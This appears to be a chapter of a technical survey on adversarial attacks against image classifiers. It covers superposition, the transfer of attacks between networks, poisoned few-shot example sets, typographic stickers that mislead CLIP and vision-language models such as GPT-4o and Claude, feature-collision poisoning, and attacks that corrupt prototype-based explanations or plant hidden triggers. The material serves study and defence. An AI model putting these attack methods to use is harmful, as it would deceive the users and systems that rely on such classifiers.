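Stevinson and colleagues work out the best attack for a network with two linear steps. The first compresses the input x into a shorter feature vector h = Ax, and the second computes the logits w_c · h. A perturbation δ moves the feature vector by Aδ, so the lead of a target class t over a source class s changes by

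(w_t − w_s) · Aδ = [Aᵀ(w_t − w_s)] · δ

The transpose Aᵀ translates a direction in feature space back into changes to the input. The vector in square brackets does not depend on δ. For a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length, the product is therefore largest when δ points the same way as that vector:

δ ∝ Aᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The best attack thus changes each input i in proportion to v_i · (w_t − w_s), where v_i is the shift in feature space from raising that input by 1, and w_t − w_s is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

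An example with three classes and two dimensions shows the effect of overlap. Each class has one input, and v_i equals the weight vector of that class. The first class has the vector (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1), so an attack from the first to the second follows (−1, 1). If the third class has the vector (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with (−1, 1) is zero and the attack leaves the third input unchanged. If the third vector is (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41, and the third input changes more than either of the other two, although it is evidence for neither the first class nor the second. A perturbation of length 1 then changes the lead by 2, compared with 1.41 when the third vector is (0.71, 0.71). With a third dimension, all three vectors could be at right angles, and the attack would leave the third input unchanged.

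Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which each input is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. Because they knew the rule, they could recompute the correct class after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct class.

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the direction the formula predicts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. The formula holds for any network made of two linear steps, compressed or not, so the match mainly confirms that PGD finds a nearly optimal direction and is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than it seems.

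Changing the amount of compression is a better test. In networks with two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7 percent with two classes to 75.8 percent with four, 31.0 percent with six and 11.1 percent with eight. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned vectors at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The only way to change its answer was to add more evidence for another class, which also changed the correct answer.

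The zero depends on the design of the task. Every input is reliable evidence for its class, so the data contain no fragile features for an uncompressed network to learn. Photographs may contain such features, and no formula gives their correct class after a perturbation. The experiment shows that superposition alone can create vulnerability, but it can't show that removing superposition would protect an image classifier.

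### Why attacks transfer between networks

A perturbation computed on one network often fools another that started from different random weights or has a different design. The accumulation of small changes does not explain this, because the two networks could have quite different weights. But it explains why one perturbation can work on many pictures, because the change in a linear classifier's logits depends only on the perturbation and not on the picture. Sutton and colleagues prove a similar result for their model.

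Fragile features offer a simple explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar data will probably pick up many of the same features, and an attack on those features will affect both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images, judged by their accuracy on ordinary photographs, were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50. With only five designs this result is suggestive, but the finding that new networks learn nothing from bugs also supports the explanation.

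For Stevinson and colleagues, what matters is whether two networks arrange their classes alike. Suppose one network's feature space is a rotated copy of another's, so that a rotation Q turns A into QA and each w_c into Qw_c. The best attack on the second network is

(QA)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = AᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Aᵀ(w_t − w_s)

because QᵀQ leaves every vector unchanged. The same perturbation is therefore best for both. If the angles between classes differ, a change that helps the attacker in one network may work against the attack in the other.

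In the artificial task, the arrangement depended on which inputs tended to occur together. When inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33 percent transferred. When all the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 percent transferred.

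In both explanations, transfer comes from the data, but one requires the two networks to use the same patterns and the other requires them to have the same angles between classes. In the artificial task, transfer varied from 5 to 98 percent even though all the networks used the same inputs as evidence for the same classes, so shared evidence is not always enough for transfer.

### Superposition in image classifiers

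Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in photographs by inserting a narrow layer, or bottleneck, before the output layer of vision transformers. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The researchers predicted these side effects for every class c from the product w_c · (w_t − w_s), then compared the predictions with how much the pixel changes raised or lowered each class's logit. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation.

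The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The last column is accuracy under PGD with a limit of 2/255.

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Correlation with predicted side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When ten classes share two dimensions, their overlap predicts the side effects well. With ten dimensions, the prediction almost fails. Neural collapse, in which classes become evenly spaced, may explain this. Ten classes need only nine dimensions to be evenly spaced, and every other class is then at the same angle to the source as to the target. The predicted side effects are therefore all zero, so they cannot correlate with the measured ones. The drop in correlation to 0.16 is a sign that the classes overlap less, not that attacks have become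 harder.

Attacks were about as successful at every width. Under attack, the network with ten dimensions kept about 15 percent of its clean accuracy, compared with 20 percent for the one with two. Stevinson and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack did not, so vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. The same figures are also evidence against overlap between classes being the main cause of vulnerability in these networks, because removing most of the overlap did not help.

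ResNet50, like many ordinary networks, has more dimensions than classes, yet Sutton and colleagues successfully attacked it on 94 percent of the ImageNet pictures they tried. Stevinson and colleagues reply that the relevant number is how many dimensions a network actually uses. They trained vision transformers without a bottleneck and increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They used a weight decay of 0.1 in their other experiments, so the effect was weak under their normal training and became strong only at much higher weight decay.

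Superposition might still matter in earlier layers, where a network represents textures, edges and parts of objects. These features could far outnumber the available dimensions even if the classes do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that this broader kind of superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

Gorton and Lewis began with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature is rarely active, such a network stores more features than it has units. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per unit, but it dropped temporarily when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so their arrangement also matters. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored, and networks trained without it had about twice as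 much overlap between features.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a ResNet18, so for that network Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet18s. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another cause. However, adversarial training may also make a network discard fragile features, leaving the autoencoder fewer features to describe. The result would then fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues equally well.

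They also found that PGD increased the number of active features in the last part of the network from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work through many small side effects. A single-step attack raised the number only to 128, so adversarial images do not always activate many extra features.

### Where the explanations conflict

The accumulation of small changes explains how thousands of tiny changes can have a large total effect. This is compatible with both fragile features and superposition, which are competing explanations of why a network is sensitive to those particular changes.

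The main disagreement is about where the vulnerability comes from. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it comes from the data, and any network trained only for accuracy will learn fragile features however many dimensions it has. In the superposition account, it comes from compression, so a network with enough dimensions could learn from the same data without becoming vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a given feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class.

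Either cause can operate alone. The invented classifier that adds up 3,072 faint differences has no compression, and one small perturbation makes it fail. The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues has no fragile features, and attacks succeed as soon as the network has to compress. Both causes could also contribute to the same attack. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment this way, suggesting that the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of features that are useful on real photographs. A new network's success on relabelled images is therefore not enough to decide between the two accounts.

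Measuring how well attacks transfer between networks could help show whether they work mainly through overlap between classes or through fragile features in the photographs. Zhu and colleagues' work on neural collapse showed that a network can learn well even if researchers fix its output weight vectors in advance. Researchers could train two groups of networks on the same photographs, representing the ten classes in two or three dimensions. Networks in one group would share a fixed arrangement of classes, while each network in the other would have a different one. If attacks work mainly through overlap, they should transfer well within the first group and poorly within the second. If they work mainly through fragile features, they should transfer about equally well in both.

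This would test only the overlap between classes in the output layer. Testing Gorton and Lewis's broader claim would require changing the amount of superposition in an image classifier's earlier layers without changing its data or accuracy. They report that no method for doing this exists.

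## Attacks that move the prototype instead of the input

An ordinary classifier's weights are fixed before it receives a new picture, so an attacker who cannot change the weights has to alter the picture. Other classifiers form their categories when they are used, from a few labelled examples or from the categories' names. Anyone who can influence those examples can change how the classifier labels an unaltered picture.

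### Categories built from a few examples

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, turned the psychologists' prototype model into a working classifier. A user supplies K labelled examples of each category, often only one or five. A trained network converts each example into a feature vector hᵢ, and the prototype of class c is the mean of its K vectors:

m_c = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_K) / K

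The classifier assigns a new input to the class with the nearest prototype. The logits are the negative squared distances to the prototypes, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

The network learns from many small practice tasks. Each task picks some classes at random, computes their prototypes from a few images and tests the result on other images of the same classes. Training adjusts the weights so that the test images land closer to their own prototype than to the others. The trained network can handle new classes without further training, because adding a class only requires computing a new mean. In tests on five unfamiliar classes from a small version of ImageNet, where guessing would score 20 percent, the network reached 49.4 percent accuracy with one example per class and 68.2 percent with five.

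An attacker can easily shift the mean when K is small. If the attacker changes one example so that its feature vector moves by v, the prototype moves by v/K. With five examples, the prototype moves a fifth as far as the example.

Suppose the cat prototype is at (0, 0) and the dog prototype is at (4, 0). Each class has one example at its prototype and four others one unit to the left of it, to the right, above and below. A new photograph of a cat lands at (1.5, 0), so its margin (the distance to the boundary at x = 2) is 0.5. The table shows what happens to this photograph when an attacker changes only the dog examples.

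| Dog examples changed | Dog prototype | Distance to cat prototype | Distance to dog prototype | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) | 1.5 | 2.5 | cat |
| One, moved from (4, 0) to (−2, 0) | (2.8, 0) | 1.5 | 1.3 | dog |
| One, moved from (4, 0) to (1.5, 0) | (3.5, 0) | 1.5 | 2.0 | cat |
| Two, moved from (4, 0) and (5, 0) to (1.5, 0) | (2.8, 0) | 1.5 | 1.3 | dog |

To change the label, the attacker must move the dog prototype closer to the photograph than the cat prototype is. If d₁ and d₂ are the photograph's distances to the cat and dog prototypes, the dog prototype must move by more than d₂ − d₁, which is 1 here. If the attacker changes only one of the K dog examples, that example must move by more than K(d₂ − d₁), or 5 units when K is 5. This puts the example on the far side of the cat prototype, where there may be no image that still looks like a dog. Copying the photograph's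 features is probably easier, since Sabour and colleagues could closely match the features of real images, but it takes two copies in this case.

### Experiments on attacked examples

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, attacked a more elaborate classifier called Simple CNAPs. It also assigns inputs to the nearest prototype, but it first adjusts its feature extractor (the part of the network that computes features) to suit the examples. The researchers altered a fifth of the examples in each class, changing each colour value by at most 5 percent of its range, or about 13 steps out of 255. They used PGD to increase the loss on a separate set of test pictures. They traced the gradient from that loss back through the whole procedure to the pixels of the examples, and so chose the changes for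 their combined effect.

For comparison, they also perturbed pictures one at a time in the usual way, so that the classifier mislabelled each one, and then put those pictures among the examples. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures that the attack had not used.

| Pictures | Clean examples | Examples altered together | Examples altered one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
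| ImageNet | 52.2% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Bird species | 71.4% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

Part of this damage may come from the altered examples' effect on the feature extractor. But when Oldewage and colleagues kept the extractor fixed, a similar attack with a limit of 10 percent still cut accuracy on ImageNet from 54.1 to 16.0 percent. In that setup the examples affect little besides the prototypes, so moving the prototypes seems enough to do serious harm.

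The attack depends on knowing the extractor. In a test on CIFAR-100, the researchers altered half the examples, changing pixel values by up to 30 percent of their range. They call such changes mostly imperceptible, although the limit is nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Accuracy fell from 54.5 to 3.6 percent on the network they had used to compute the attack, but only from 40.1 to 28.9 percent on a second network trained on the same data with a different extractor. Altering the pictures one at a time lowered the second network's accuracy about as much, to 29.9 percent, so altering them together had no clear advantage there.

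If an attacker controls all K examples of a class, moving each one by v moves the prototype by v, whereas moving only one of them would move it by v/K. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) describes an attack of this kind, in which the substituted images look like the class and the classifier groups them together, but it assigns most genuine members of the class elsewhere. A user who checks that the examples look right and are grouped together would find nothing wrong.

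A trimmed average can limit the damage if the attacker controls only a minority of the examples. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) measures the distance from the new input to each example of a class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. With five examples per class, it discards two distances at each end, which leaves the median. For the photograph at (1.5, 0), the median distance is 1.8 to the cat examples and 2.7 to the dog examples. No single altered example can reverse that order. At worst, altering one dog example lowers the dog median to 2.5, and altering one cat example leaves the cat median at 1.8. Altering two dog examples to match the photograph's features exactly would lower the dog median to 1.5 and change the label to dog.

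The same reasoning gives a guarantee for any input. The classifier computes the largest average distance that a given number of altered examples could produce for the predicted class, and the smallest they could produce for each rival. If the predicted class's largest distance is below every rival's smallest, no attack of that size can change the label. Wang and colleagues used features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. They report that their method tolerated more altered examples than ordinary prototypical networks and was about as accurate without an attack.

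### Categories built from names

Snell and colleagues also described prototypes that need no example images at all. A second network converts a description of each class into a point in the same space as the images, and that point serves as the prototype. CLIP works in a similar way on a much larger scale. It has one network for images and one for text, and training on captioned pictures brings each picture's feature vector close to that of its caption. To classify a photograph as a clock or a taxi, one feeds short phrases containing the two names to the text network. The photograph gets the name whose vector t_c has the highest cosine with the photograph's vector h:

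predicted class = the c for which cos(h, t_c) is largest

The prototype of "clock" here is the position of a phrase in embedding space, rather than a class mean or a stored example. That position depends on how people wrote about clocks in millions of captions.

Class names can also make a category built from examples harder to corrupt. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) added the distance to the class name's vector to Wang and colleagues' trimmed average. They assumed that an attacker could change examples in any way but could not change the names. With five classes from CIFAR-100 and ten examples of each, the combined method classified 98 percent of test pictures correctly. For 96 percent of test pictures, it was also guaranteed to stay correct whichever three examples an attacker altered. Without the names, the figures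 were 88 and 72 percent. Each figure is based on only 50 test pictures, so small differences between methods mean little.

With five altered examples, both guarantees dropped to zero, because the attacker could control half of one class's examples and trimming four distances from each end could no longer remove them all. Such an attack would not necessarily succeed on every picture, but the method cannot rule it out for any of them.

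### Words written in the picture

An attacker who can't change the names can still write one of them in the scene, which is called a typographic attack. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies household robots, Gabriel Goh and colleagues first described this weakness in CLIP. When they stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever the label named.

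A typographic attack changes the input and leaves the prototypes in place, but it belongs with the attacks on prototypes because it exploits where they come from. CLIP's prototypes are the positions of words in its embedding space, and its image network has learned to recognize written words, so writing "taxi" on a picture of a clock can move the picture towards the prototype for "taxi". The attacker needs neither gradients nor access to the weights. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the change is easy to see, but few people would mistake the clock for a taxi because of it.

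*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each photographed beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The photographs covered 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the writing painted over. Every model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower when the writing was visible. One widely used version from OpenAI fell from 99.2 to 33.9 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which means it usually chose the word on the note.

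Larger CLIP-type models were no more resistant than small ones, and larger notes did more damage. Models with the same design scored between 68 and 92 percent on the attacked photographs, depending on which collection of captioned images they had learned from. A model trained on a large web collection scored 88.7 percent, while one trained on the part of that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as well matched to its captions scored 71.2 percent. The selection may explain the drop. CLIP presumably gives high ratings to pictures whose written words repeat the caption, so the selection would favour pictures that a model can match to their captions by reading the words instead of recognising what is shown.

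Large vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, often contain a CLIP-type image network. Westerhoff and colleagues presented the same two choices to these models in a written question.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
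| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the OpenAI image network that scored 33.9 percent by itself. The larger language model apparently makes up for much of that weakness, perhaps because it can treat the word as a note beside the object. But the 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA, so size alone is not enough. Replacing LLaVA's image network with a more resistant one brought no clear improvement in a preliminary test. The commercial models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and these scores may not apply to their successors. The sticky notes were also a fairly crude attack. *Not What You Asked For* reports that SceneTAP, which uses a language model to plan the wording and placement of text so that it looks natural in the scene, misled leading vision-language models even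 in physical surroundings.

More recent work confirms that CLIP is still vulnerable to misleading text in images and traces the problem to particular parts of the network. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tested five CLIP models of different sizes. Average accuracy was 81.5 percent on ordinary photographs and between 46 and 58 percent on four sets of pictures with misleading words. The researchers then looked for the attention heads (units that gather information from selected patches of the image) that respond to writing. They could find these heads without any labels because the pictures each one responds to have little in common except text, whereas the pictures that a head for ducks responds to resemble one another.

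Stopping those heads from passing on information from the image patches raised accuracy on the four attacked sets to between 70 and 82 percent, but lowered it by one point on ordinary photographs. Intervening only when a head was unusually active reduced that loss to 0.2 points but gave less protection. *Dyslexify* (2025) had used the same kind of intervention earlier, but its search for the heads required labelled images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that suppressing such components also helped several large vision-language models answer questions about pictures with misleading text. However, a model that ignores writing may be of little use for reading a road sign or a medicine label.

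### Poisoned training images

An attacker can also exploit the training of an ordinary output layer. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced feature collision. The attacker chooses a target picture, such as a particular photograph of an aeroplane, that they want the finished classifier to call a frog. They then slightly alter a photograph of a frog until its features match those of the target. The search is nearly the same as that of Sabour and colleagues, but it penalises large pixel changes instead of setting a fixed limit. The altered picture goes into the training set with the correct label, "frog", so a person who checks the data has no reason to remove it.

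Suppose the network has a single feature. All the clean frogs are below 0, the target aeroplane is at 1 and the other aeroplanes are above 2. Any boundary between 0 and 2 separates the clean training pictures. If training puts it at 0.8, the classifier correctly labels the target an aeroplane. Once the training set also includes a picture labelled "frog" at 1, only a boundary between 1 and 2 separates all the training pictures. The unaltered target is then on the frog side.

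Poisoning one image in a class of 5,000 training images moves the class mean by only 1/5,000 of that image's own shift. But training an ordinary classifier also adjusts the weight vectors to classify the poisoned image correctly, which moves the boundary. In a prototypical network, an altered example has influence only through its share of the average.

Feature collision works best when the victim keeps an existing feature extractor and trains only a new output layer. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls it reliable when the attacker knows the network's weights, but different extractors map the same pictures to different features. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that if training also updates the extractor, the poisoned frog and the aeroplane can drift apart again, and the attack then fails. Later methods, such as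 *MetaPoison* (2020), do not need the collision. In one *MetaPoison* test, every attack succeeded once about 25 of the 50,000 training images (0.05 percent) were poisoned.

### What each attacker must control

The table compares the basic form of each attack with an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker has to know | What the classifier gets wrong |
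|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | The input | The weights, a similar network or the answers to many queries | The altered input |
| Poisoned example set | Some of the K examples | The feature extractor | One chosen input, or most later inputs |
| Typographic attack | The input, or the scene in front of the camera | The name of a wrong class | Inputs in which the word is visible |
| Feature collision | A few training images, but not their labels | The feature extractor and the target picture | The target picture |

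Typographic attacks require the least, since anyone with a pen can attempt one. To poison a small example set, an attacker needs access to the user's data. This is realistic if the user downloads five pictures per class from the internet, but much less so if the user takes the photographs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit on the threat they study. Feature collision also requires the attacker to have the target picture before training begins. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) notes that earlier attacks of this type aimed at one image at a time, so ordinary variation in how a camera captures the object could defeat them. Its method aims at several images at once.

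## Attacks on classifiers that explain their decisions by prototypes

A prototypical network uses its averages only to classify. Other prototype-based networks also show their prototypes to the user as reasons for a decision. An attacker can then target the explanation as well as the label, and can make the explanation wrong while the label stays correct.

### How ProtoPNet works

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known network of this kind, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet). They modelled it on how people justify a difficult identification, by pointing to a part of the picture and naming what it resembles. Their main test used photographs of 200 bird species.

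ProtoPNet passes a photograph through a convolutional network, which produces a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors. Each vector mainly describes one region of the picture. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes per bird species, or 2,000 in total. Each prototype is the feature vector of a patch from a training photograph, such as the head of a particular sparrow.

The network then compares each prototype p with every vector z in the grid and turns the distance into a similarity score:

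s = log[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Only the highest of the 49 scores counts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 for one of Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

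Finally, for each class, an output layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights start at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The table shows the calculation for two species with two prototypes each, using invented scores.

| Prototype | Similarity | Effect on clay-coloured sparrow | Effect on Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 4.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 |
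| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing bars | 3.0 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 1.5 | −0.75 | +1.5 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing bars | 1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Logit | | 5.75 | −1.0 |

Softmax turns these logits into a probability of 0.999 for the clay-coloured sparrow. For each prototype, the user sees a box around the best-matching part of the photograph, next to the training patch it matched. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts such an explanation into words: the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow "because its head looks like that prototypical head from a clay-colored sparrow".

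Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its features and prototypes together. The loss has two terms besides the usual one. The first is smaller when each training image has a patch close to some prototype of its own class, and the second is smaller when all the image's patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. The learned prototypes are points in feature space that don't yet correspond to actual image patches, so the second stage moves each one to the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. The third stage adjusts the output weights.

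Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if the prototypes move only a short way in the second stage, the correct class's logit falls by at most a limited amount. They report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks built on the same convolutional layers.

### The assumption of visible resemblance

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, state that these explanations work only if two patches look similar to a person exactly when their feature vectors are close together. Otherwise a user comparing the patches will see a resemblance, or fail to see one, for reasons unrelated to the network's score. To understand the score, the user would have to interpret the feature vectors, which prototypes were supposed to make unnecessary.

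Training does little to guarantee this. The two extra loss terms measure distances in feature space, and the features come from the same convolutional layers as in an ordinary classifier. Sabour and colleagues had already shown that a slightly altered image of a car can have nearly the same features as an image of a dog.

### Digits that match the wrong prototype

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked PrototypeDL, a forerunner of ProtoPNet that compares whole images instead of patches. Their version had 15 prototypes for the ten handwritten digits. They used PGD to move each image away from the prototypes of its own digit and towards those of other digits, while penalizing changes to the predicted label.

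Before the attack, one image of a 2 was 0.23 from the nearest prototype, which also showed a 2. After the attack, the nearest prototype showed a 0 and was 0.94 away, while the two prototypes for 2 were 1.12 and 1.29 away. The network still labelled the image "2", so a user would see a 0 as the explanation for that label. Across the test set, nearly all clean images were closer to the prototypes of the correct digit than to those of any other digit. After the attack, the distances to the prototypes of the correct digit and to those of the closest wrong digit had almost the same distribution.

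The label can stay the same because the output layer weighs all 15 distances, not just the distance to the nearest prototype. The attack was strong because it could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, far more than the usual 8/255.

An explanation can also mislead without an attack. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that separates handwritten zeros from all other digits with 99.83 percent accuracy. One of its four prototypes clearly depicts a 0, and the twelve test images closest to it are all zeros. Yet the output weights, converted to probabilities, tie this prototype to the class "others" at 66 percent. The network still classified the twelve images correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed this one. A user who saw only the prototype's picture could not tell which class it supported. ProtoPNet reduces this risk by assigning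 each prototype to a class from the start and giving it a positive weight for that class.

### A head prototype that matches the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on the same bird photographs. They chose a prototype that matched a sensible part of a picture, such as the head, and used PGD to alter the picture so that the prototype matched a different part more strongly and the original part less. In one example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher similarity score than it originally had for the head. No colour value changed by more than 8/255, and the network still classified the species correctly.

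ProtoPNet's design makes such an attack easier because the network keeps only each prototype's highest score, not its location in the image. If the head prototype's highest score of 4.0 comes from the stomach instead of the head, the logits stay the same.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues attacked 200 correctly classified pictures per network. For each picture, they tried the attack on the five best-matching prototypes and counted a success if at least one came to match another place better than its original one. They then repeated the test on adversarially trained networks. The table also gives the networks' accuracy on clean pictures and under an ordinary PGD attack on the label.

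| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Pictures with a moved prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The criterion for success is generous, because an attack only has to move the match for one prototype out of five to any other part of the picture. Some of the moved matches may therefore look less absurd than matching a head to a stomach. The zeros in the third column do not depend on that criterion, and they show that deciding by prototypes gave these networks no protection against ordinary attacks on the label.

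A second experiment tested the reverse assumption, that patches that look alike to people also match for the network. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. Three ProtoPNets classified 80 to 82 percent of the test pictures correctly when the test pictures of the same species were compressed, but only 45 to 50 percent when none were. The similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes also dropped sharply.

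The networks had evidently learned to treat traces of compression as evidence for certain species. These traces are artefacts in Buckner's sense, since they come from the file format and not from the birds. But the explanation for a compressed picture still showed a plausible part of a bird, with no sign that compression mattered. This can happen without an attacker if the training pictures come from sources that save their files differently. Compressing a random half of the training pictures, whatever the species, largely closed the gap in accuracy and made the similarity scores less erratic.

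### Influence from outside the box

The box that ProtoPNet draws around a matching part can mislead too. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring areas, so a feature vector depends on a larger area of the image than its own cell in the 7-by-7 grid. A match that seems to involve only the bird's head may therefore depend partly on the branch behind it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure this with an attack that uses PGD to change only the pixels outside the box, lowering the similarity of the best-matching prototype. If the match depended only on the contents of the box, the attack would have no effect. In one of their examples, the similarity fell by 75 percent.

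They also measure how far the box moves:

location change = 1 − (area shared by both boxes) / (area covered by either box)

The location change is 0 if the box stays put and 1 if the old and new boxes do not overlap. If a box moves sideways by half its width, the shared area is a third of the total area the boxes cover, so the location change is 0.67. Two other measures are the number of prototypes of other classes that overtake the original one and the drop in accuracy.

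### Birds explained by cars

ProtoViT adapts the idea to vision transformers. Each prototype consists of up to four small patches, and the similarity score is the sum of their cosine similarities with the best-matching patches of the input, so the highest possible score is 4. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained three such networks to recognise the 200 bird species. They then replaced every prototype with the closest patch from a collection of car photographs and trained the networks for ten more passes through the bird pictures. For comparison, they did the same with patches from 13 kinds of bird not among the 200. The table shows the accuracy on bird photographs.

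| Vision transformer | Original prototypes | Patches of unfamiliar birds | Patches of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The best network lost only 1.5 percentage points, and the smallest network lost 6.7. The best network did no better with birds than with cars. The explanations became absurd. One network recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight (a score of 3.23 out of 4). Another prototype matched black wings with black car doors.

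A network can recognise birds by comparing them with cars partly because its output layer can adapt to almost any set of reference points. A ship's distances from a few landmarks fix its position whatever the landmarks look like, and 2,000 similarity scores likewise contain much information about where a picture lies in feature space. The study of handwritten digits supports this explanation, since the network was about as accurate when random prototypes that stayed fixed replaced the learned ones.

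High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. But the choice of car patches did affect accuracy. When Baniecki and Biecek instead gave the car pictures random species labels and used them in normal training, accuracy was on average about 9 points lower than with the closest patches. Chen and colleagues' result about moving prototypes suggests why closeness helps. That result depends on distances in feature space, not on what a patch depicts, so a car patch would do as well as an equally close bird patch.

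Many of the matches in the experiment paired parts of the same colour, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork, a resemblance that a person can also see. The network may also have matched birds to the bird prototypes largely by colour, but a user who saw two blue wings side by side would have assumed that the wings mattered. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias.

Replacing the prototypes requires full access to the network. A user would soon notice the cars, but patches of unfamiliar birds would be much harder to spot. Baniecki and Biecek also found that an attacker who controls the training can plant a hidden trigger that changes a network's answers while its explanations look normal.

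### PIP-Net and unfamiliar images

Some designs never move prototypes to the nearest training patch, so an attacker can't exploit that step. One of them is PIP-Net, which learns its prototypes partly by matching differently altered versions of the same picture. It gives each prototype a score between 0 and 1 for its presence in the picture, and the output layer uses non-negative weights to turn these scores into points for each class. If a picture contains no prototype that counts towards any class, every class gets close to zero points and the network can abstain, which would solve the earlier problem of the teapot.

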